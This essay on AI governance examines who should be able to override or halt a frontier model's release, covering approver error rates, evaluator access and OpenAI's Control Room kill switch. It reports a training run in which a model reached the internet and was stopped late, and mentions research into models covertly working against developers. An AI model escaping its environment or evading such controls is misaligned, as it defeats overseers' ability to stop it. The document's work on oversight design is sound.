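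In addition to the ordinary exception, the nuclear regulations in the eCFR contain one for a national security emergency. Only an act of Congress or an order or directive from the president can establish such an emergency. The plant's operator does not have to judge whether the country is in danger, and an official cannot create the emergency just by demanding action. An AI developer could similarly ask for a written order that cites its legal authority and specifies the task and the end date.

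Governments also skip their own procedures. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court found that the Pentagon had not followed mandatory steps before excluding Anthropic, but treated this as a harmless error. A developer can't count on a court to enforce those steps later, which is another reason to get both the government's request and the developer's own reasons in writing at the time.

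### Emergency stops

An emergency stop should need much less justification than an emergency release, because a wrong stop is usually easier to undo. Suppose pausing a training run for six hours costs $3 million and would prevent $300 million in damage if a suspected security breach is real. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 1 percent. Anyone who had to confirm the breach first would often stop too late.

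OpenAI has three arrangements for urgent danger. The oldest, a fast track for its Safety Advisory Group, was already in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Under the current edition, the group's chair should also coordinate with the chief executive or a delegate for an "immediate reaction." OpenAI's example is a change in its understanding of a model's safety. The clause therefore seems meant for a model that turns out to be dangerous, although an urgent review would be just as useful when the danger comes from delay. The clause sets no deadline and does not let the chair stop anything alone.

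Under the second arrangement, staff must pause work unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened on the night before Challenger's launch. The rule applies to the highest-priority alerts, which go to the safety, security and research teams, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Because the monitoring system may take 30 minutes to issue an alert, a model could continue for about an hour even if both targets were met.

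This rule was tested a month later, on September 20, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that, according to Business Today. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped. They shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports. OpenAI's rule would have required a pause far sooner if the alert was in the highest category. The public accounts don't make clear whether it was, but the staff's confusion is a problem either way, because stopping by default is useful only if people know when the default applies.

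In November OpenAI introduced the third arrangement, a system called Control Room that can cut off any research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job receives an identification number, and a job in which a model acts as an agent must also be linked to an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses all later requests from that job. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

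The design has two strengths. Control Room can stop a job without relying on the job to shut itself down, so the shutdown works even on a program that is faulty or resists it. If Control Room fails, no research job can get output from a model until Control Room is working again. The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this block on output first covered research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI checks for models running outside the system.

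The 35 seconds begin when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came while people worked out what to do. Control Room would have made it easy to stop the run, but it could not have helped them decide whether to do so. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

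Restarting a job needs stricter rules than stopping it. If any manager can resume a job a minute after a junior employee stops it, the employee's power to stop it has little effect. Resuming before the teams have explained the alarm is a release override, and the eight conditions should apply to it. After the September incident, OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider. This is a good example of a narrower restart because it removed the access through which the model had escaped.

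### Whether anyone would follow the test in a crisis

People in a crisis may not have time to work through eight conditions and a formula. If the test is too demanding, they may ignore it and bypass the gate without a record, instead of documenting an override. On this view, it would be better to trust a sensible executive and review the decision afterwards.

The objection is right that emergencies leave little time for paperwork, and the nuclear rule allows for this. Before acting, an operator must judge that the public needs protection, see no adequate lawful alternative and get one approval. The phone call and written report come later. A release override can work the same way. Before acting, the executive would need only a few sentences to state who will be hurt, why nothing within the rules is enough, what the model may do and for whom, and when the permission ends. If the danger allowed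 no more time, the full calculation could follow the same day.

But few AI releases will be as urgent as a fire in an aircraft. Preparing a model for new users takes hours or days, which is enough time to write those sentences and call a second expert. An executive who claims there was no time for either would need to explain why they couldn't be done while engineers prepared the launch.

A usable exception also makes rule-breaking easier to recognize. If the rules allowed no emergency releases, a conscientious executive and a reckless one would both have to break them, and the board would find it harder to punish the reckless one. If using the exception takes ten minutes, someone who bypasses it has less of an excuse. The developer should protect people who use the exception in good faith, even when they turn out to be wrong, because fear of punishment would lead them to act without leaving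 a record.

Practice would help more than longer rules. Staff who had rehearsed responding to a model's escape from the training environment might not have been confused in September about whether to stop the run. In the 2025 edition of its framework, OpenAI lowered the priority of safety drills in favor of continuous testing by people who try to defeat its safeguards. This testing can find weak safeguards, but it does not teach an executive and a reviewer how to decide within an hour whether 20 security teams should get Heron.

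An executive determined to ignore the test could still do so, but a developer can make that harder by building the test into the release system. Control Room already requires an approved safety case for certain research jobs. The system that serves Heron to customers could likewise stay offline until someone filed either the reviewers' approval or a signed override with an expiry date. Access under an override would end on that date unless the reviewers had approved the model.

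## Who should hold the override

A developer that allows signed overrides must decide who may sign them. Candidates differ in what they know and how quickly they can act. They also differ in whether they rely on the company for their pay or job, whether they could be dismissed for refusing to sign, and who can hold them accountable for a bad decision.

| Holder | Knowledge | Speed | Independence of pay and appointment | Protection from dismissal | Answerability |
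|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | Broad, but second-hand on the tests | Minutes | Low, especially with a large shareholding | Strong if staff and investors are loyal | To the board, if it can act |
| Chief executive and safety officer | Broad and technical | Hours | Low if the chief executive appoints the officer | Weak for the officer | Shared, so each can blame the other |
| Internal safety group with a veto | Best on the tests, weaker on the cost of delay | Hours or days | Low if the chief executive appoints it | Weak unless the board must approve removals | Usually to the chief executive |
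| Board committee | Depends on what people tell it | Days, or hours with a member on call | Good if members hold no shares | Moderate | To the company's owners and the courts |
| Independent trust | Thin | Days or weeks | High | Strong | Weak, since few people can replace the trustees |
| Outside evaluator | Technical, within the access it gets | Days or weeks | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Weak if the developer can end the contract | To its own board and its reputation |
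| Regulator | Good if it can hire experts | Weeks or months | High toward the company, lower toward politicians | Strong against the company | To courts and the legislature |
| Nobody, so the company must change the rule in public | Whatever a public debate brings out | Weeks | No single person to pressure, but the company writes the rule | Not applicable | To the public |

These ratings are judgments, and a developer could improve several of them. The people who know Heron best mostly depend on the company for their income, so choosing who holds the override partly means deciding how much knowledge to give up for independence.

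### The case for the chief executive

Heron's reviewers know how often attackers defeat its filters, but they may not know that criminals are attacking hospitals, or that the security team has enough staff free to watch an early launch closely. The chief executive is the only person at the company whose job is to weigh all of this.

A single decision-maker also can't deadlock. Suppose a trick for getting weapons advice from a model is spreading and a better filter is ready. If two people must approve the change and they disagree, the old filter stays in place. Having one person sign also makes it clear who is responsible. People in the obedience experiments shifted responsibility to whoever had given the order, and five signatories could shift it to one another.

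Reviewers with a veto would also have lopsided incentives. They would face an investigation if they passed a model that killed people, but few people would ever find out if they held back one that would have saved lives. Janet Woodcock made a similar complaint about drug regulation at the FDA, and it applies to any group whose only task is to prevent harmful releases.

### The case against

Responsibility deters a chief executive only if someone can enforce it. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days. Even a lasting dismissal would come after the launch, and no penalty for one person would be proportionate to a $200 billion disaster.

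The chief executive has a broad view, but much of their information comes from people whose careers they control. In one of the experiments, finance chiefs changed their figures after a polite request. A chief executive could therefore weigh the trade-offs honestly but still rely on a finding that someone had softened.

The chief executive's own money is also at stake. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share sales. As an invented example, suppose Heron's chief executive owned 1 percent of a company worth $1 trillion, and launching on time would raise its value by 2 percent. The launch would be worth $200 million to the person deciding whether it was safe, while a salaried reviewer would have nothing comparable to gain.

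Some chief executives may have excellent judgment, as the best tenth of the bail judges did. But the board cannot tell in advance whether its own does, and a developer makes too few release decisions for the board to learn this from results. The case for executive authority therefore supports having one person propose an override and answer for it, but it does not show that this person should be able to act alone when there is time to get someone else's consent.

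### What a second signature adds

Suppose each approver wrongly passes an unsafe model 20 percent of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10 percent of the time. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, since no developer is known to have measured its approvers' errors.

If a single approver passes 20 percent of unsafe models and blocks 10 percent of sound ones, two approvers who must agree, and whose mistakes are independent, pass 4 percent of unsafe models (0.2 × 0.2). They also block 19 percent of sound models (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), because either can refuse.

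Real approvers often make the same mistake, because they rely on the same flawed test or one defers to the other. Correlation measures this on a scale that runs here from 0, for unrelated mistakes, to 1, for identical ones. If each approver has an error rate of *p* and the correlation is *r*, both make the mistake with probability:

***p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)**

If each approver has an error rate of 0.2 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the probability that both approve an unsafe model is 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.16, or 16.8 percent. Out of 100 unsafe models, a single approver would let through about 20. Adding a second approver would stop about 16 of those if the two erred independently, but only about three with this correlation.

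| Who must agree | Unsafe models passed | Sound models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 10% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.8 | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 19% |
| Three, independent | 0.8% | 27.1% |

A safety officer who nearly always agrees with the chief executive will stop few bad models, but will also delay few good ones. Both effects of the second signature shrink equally if the two signers' judgments are as closely correlated for one kind of mistake as for the other. The danger is that directors and the public will think two people have checked Heron when, in effect, one has.

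The case for a second independent approver is stronger when more of the models under review are unsafe. Suppose that 10 of every 100 ordinary releases are unsafe. A second approver would stop 1.6 more unsafe models but block 8.1 more safe ones. Now suppose the approvers review 100 requests to override the gate. These models have already failed it, so perhaps half are unsafe. The second approver would then stop 8 more unsafe models and block 4.5 more safe ones.

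If each wrongly blocked release cost $1 billion, as the two-month delay did in the earlier example, requiring a second signature on those 100 override requests would cost $4.5 billion. That would be worthwhile if the unsafe models it stopped would have caused more than about $560 million of damage each, on average. A 0.3 percent chance of a $200 billion disaster from each unsafe model would exceed that threshold. For the 100 ordinary releases, the chance would have to be about 2.5 percent. A developer could therefore reasonably let one person approve models that have passed the gate and require two for an override.

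Adding a third approver is a worse trade-off than adding the second. On the same 100 override requests, the third would stop 1.6 more unsafe models but also block about four more sound ones. Making the second approver more independent would usually do more good than adding a third.

### Choosing the second signer

A safety officer is the easiest choice, and Anthropic already pairs one with its chief executive. The officer understands the tests and is available at short notice. But research on fraud suggests that executives are poor checks on the chief executive who appointed them. The developer could make the officer less dependent on the chief executive by having the board appoint the officer, set their pay and approve any dismissal.

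Informal contact with directors is weaker protection. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues write that Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, had been coordinating with board members and top executives on his work with outside groups. Whichever account of the dismissals is right, an employee who relies on a director's goodwill cannot be sure that the director will be consulted before a dismissal.

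The internal safety group knows the most about Heron, but the chief executive wants to set aside that group's finding. If the group held the override, it would only be reconsidering its own decision, which is worth doing first but doesn't provide a fresh opinion.

A member of a board safety committee is a better second signer for most overrides. Directors who own no shares gain little from a launch, and the chief executive can't simply dismiss them. They know less about the tests, so they need the reviewers' original finding, their own adviser, and the power to order another test. Without these, they would depend on the chief executive's summary and would often make the same mistakes as the chief executive.

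A trust is further from the work, and its members may meet too rarely to handle an urgent case. Its independence is more useful for choosing who decides. Trustees could, for instance, appoint the committee's members and protect them from removal after an unpopular refusal.

For Heron, the chief executive would propose the override in writing, and a committee member on call would approve or refuse it. If the danger left no time to reach that member, the chief executive and the head of safety could act together for 24 hours. After that, Heron's access would lapse unless the committee member had signed. This would keep one person answerable for proposing the override and prevent an absent member from blocking an emergency response.

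### Internal audit

The second signer decides before a release, and someone else has to check afterwards whether the developer followed its own procedure. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that AI companies adopt an arrangement common in banking and other industries. Product and research teams would manage the risks they create, risk and compliance staff would advise and challenge them, and internal auditors would check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

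Schuett's *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that internal auditors should be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers someone to contact. Schuett concedes that an audit team costs money and slows work down, and that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits. He also concedes that the benefits depend on auditors being able and willing to report problems. Internal auditors have reported pressure in surveys, which supports this last concern.

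Auditors should not hold the override, since they would have to audit their own decisions. They are better placed to look for unreported overrides and launches that skipped the gate.

Published frameworks contain little about this kind of audit. A late-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute shows that OpenAI's and Anthropic's audit provisions concerned security, such as protection against theft, and that Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention audits. A thorough audit of Heron's security could still miss that the chief executive launched it against advice.

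### What became of the embedded evaluators

Outsiders could also do this checking. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down so that work on preventing harm could catch up. His first step was to give "embedded evaluators" from outside organizations ongoing, employee-like access, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would verify that a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow and report incidents. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

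Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why such access is needed in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months. A test of the model alone also cannot show how the company responds to warnings, so it would not reveal an override at the internal gate.

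The negotiations over publication were difficult. Unnamed sources told Reuters that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR had begun work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. OpenAI announced its agreements with four organizations on November 16. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* publishes that organization's conditions in detail, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for the other three. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger known as thezvi.)

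| Evaluator | Assignment | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring planned | One training run at first | Redaction of confidential information |
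| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer (six staff, four months) | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview | Nothing from employee conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
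| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Few details announced | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Anthropic has so far come closer to keeping its promise. If Heron were Anthropic's model and its executives had overruled the reviewers, METR's staff might find the reviewers' objection in internal records. Anthropic could not veto a METR finding about its practices, though it could require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

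OpenAI's evaluators are less likely to discover an override, because their assignments mostly concern how models behave and how well safeguards detect bad behavior. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to tell Apollo quietly that the chief executive had ignored the reviewers.

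Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. The first phase doesn't fulfill OpenAI's pledge, but it is too early to conclude that OpenAI has abandoned it.

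Transluce's access to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a better term than the criticism suggests, because the committee can halt a release. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes to it directly, even when it can't publish. OpenAI would strengthen its gate considerably if it gave every evaluator the same access and asked one evaluator to examine disputed releases.

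### Whether evaluators should have a vote

The terms announced so far do not give any evaluator a vote on releases. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. It proposes that evaluators verify or disprove the developer's safety claims. Under this design, Heron's evaluators would report whether its filters hold, and the chief executive and the committee would have to respond to that report before an override took effect.

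This is a better role for evaluators than a right to approve overrides. An evaluator that had approved Heron's release could hardly investigate it impartially later. Evaluators may also have too little time to understand a company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The team had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents whose judgment it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, but its account of the investigation's limits relies partly on the team's own report.

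Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further difficulty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those that hold shares in the company or depend on it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it would still risk that business by publishing a damaging report.

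Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI except computing, equipment and workspace. Few organizations could afford to do this for every developer. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says evaluators need a viable business model. Developers could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the evaluators. That would weaken each developer's influence over its evaluator, although the fund would still depend on the industry for money.

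### Regulators and rules without exceptions

A regulator has legal powers that evaluators lack, and a company cannot remove it by ending a contract. But an agency that had to approve every override would need staff who understood each new model, and it could be slow in an emergency. It would also not be fully independent, since politicians can overrule it, as Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA on Plan B.

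Current proposals mostly concern the power to stop a release. According to Outlook India, Anthropic argues in a policy paper that government should be able to intervene in the deployment of AI systems that present significant risks. In October 2026, however, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that the draft seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model, while displacing much state law. Amodei answered that Anthropic could have handled the matter better (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A stop power that the government could almost never use would add little to the company's internal controls.

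In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei accepts that risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei proposes five minimum elements for legislation and opposes broad pre-emption of state law.

The remaining option is to let nobody override the gate. The developer could then release Heron only if the model passed or if the company publicly changed the rule. This would protect reviewers from pressure to make an exception and let the public criticize the company's reasons before the launch. But it would be too slow in an emergency such as an attack on hospitals. A company could also avoid the gate by amending the rule on the morning of a launch, so any change would need a waiting period of perhaps 30 days. Developers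 may resist the delay. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has defended Anthropic's 2026 policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

A rule without exceptions best suits publishing the weights of a dangerous model, because an emergency override has to expire and the developer can't end access to weights once they are published. Even if publishing the weights would help hospitals, the developer could usually help them by running the model on its own computers instead.

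### Why more people should be able to stop than release

Suppose ten people at Heron's developer can each release a model alone, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly releasing an unsafe one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). When any member of a group can take a step alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

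By the same arithmetic, a widely held stop override is useful. If each of the ten has only a 30 percent chance of noticing that a training run has become dangerous, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will notice and stop it (1 − 0.7¹⁰). False alarms also increase. If each person wrongly stops 1 percent of safe runs, the group will stop nearly 10 percent. That is tolerable when a stop delays work by a few hours and the danger is severe.

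But giving many people the power to stop a release can keep a company from releasing sound models. If ten people could each block a release permanently, and each independently and wrongly objected to 10 percent of sound models, the company would never release about 65 percent of them. Blocking a model also harms people outside the company, such as patients who would have received better advice. People might also use a veto to win arguments about other matters or to delay a colleague's project.

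How long someone can stop a release should depend on their seniority. Any member of the safety staff could stop Heron for a day, the head of safety for a week, and only the board committee for longer. Each extension would need a written reason from someone who had looked at the evidence again. A junior employee's stop would then give senior staff time to investigate, and would delay the release by only a day if it was mistaken. Nobody should be able to stop the same release repeatedly without new evidence.

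Adding approvers can also make each one less careful. Each may assume that the others have read the file, especially if refusals are rare and approval takes only a click. The earlier calculation, in which two independent approvers passed 4 percent of unsafe models, assumed that each was as careful as when deciding alone and passed 20 percent. If sharing the work raised each approver's rate to 45 percent, the pair would pass about 20 percent (0.45 × 0.45), the same as one approver deciding alone, and the second signature would add delay without making releases safer.

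This is a reason to have two signers instead of five, and to give them different work. The chief executive could describe the harm that waiting would cause, while the committee member questioned the reviewers about the risk of going ahead. Each would write down a view before seeing the other's. The developer could also tell the signers that it will occasionally send them a test file describing a model with a serious defect. If they approved one, the board would learn, before a decision on a real model depended on it, that the second signature had become a formality.
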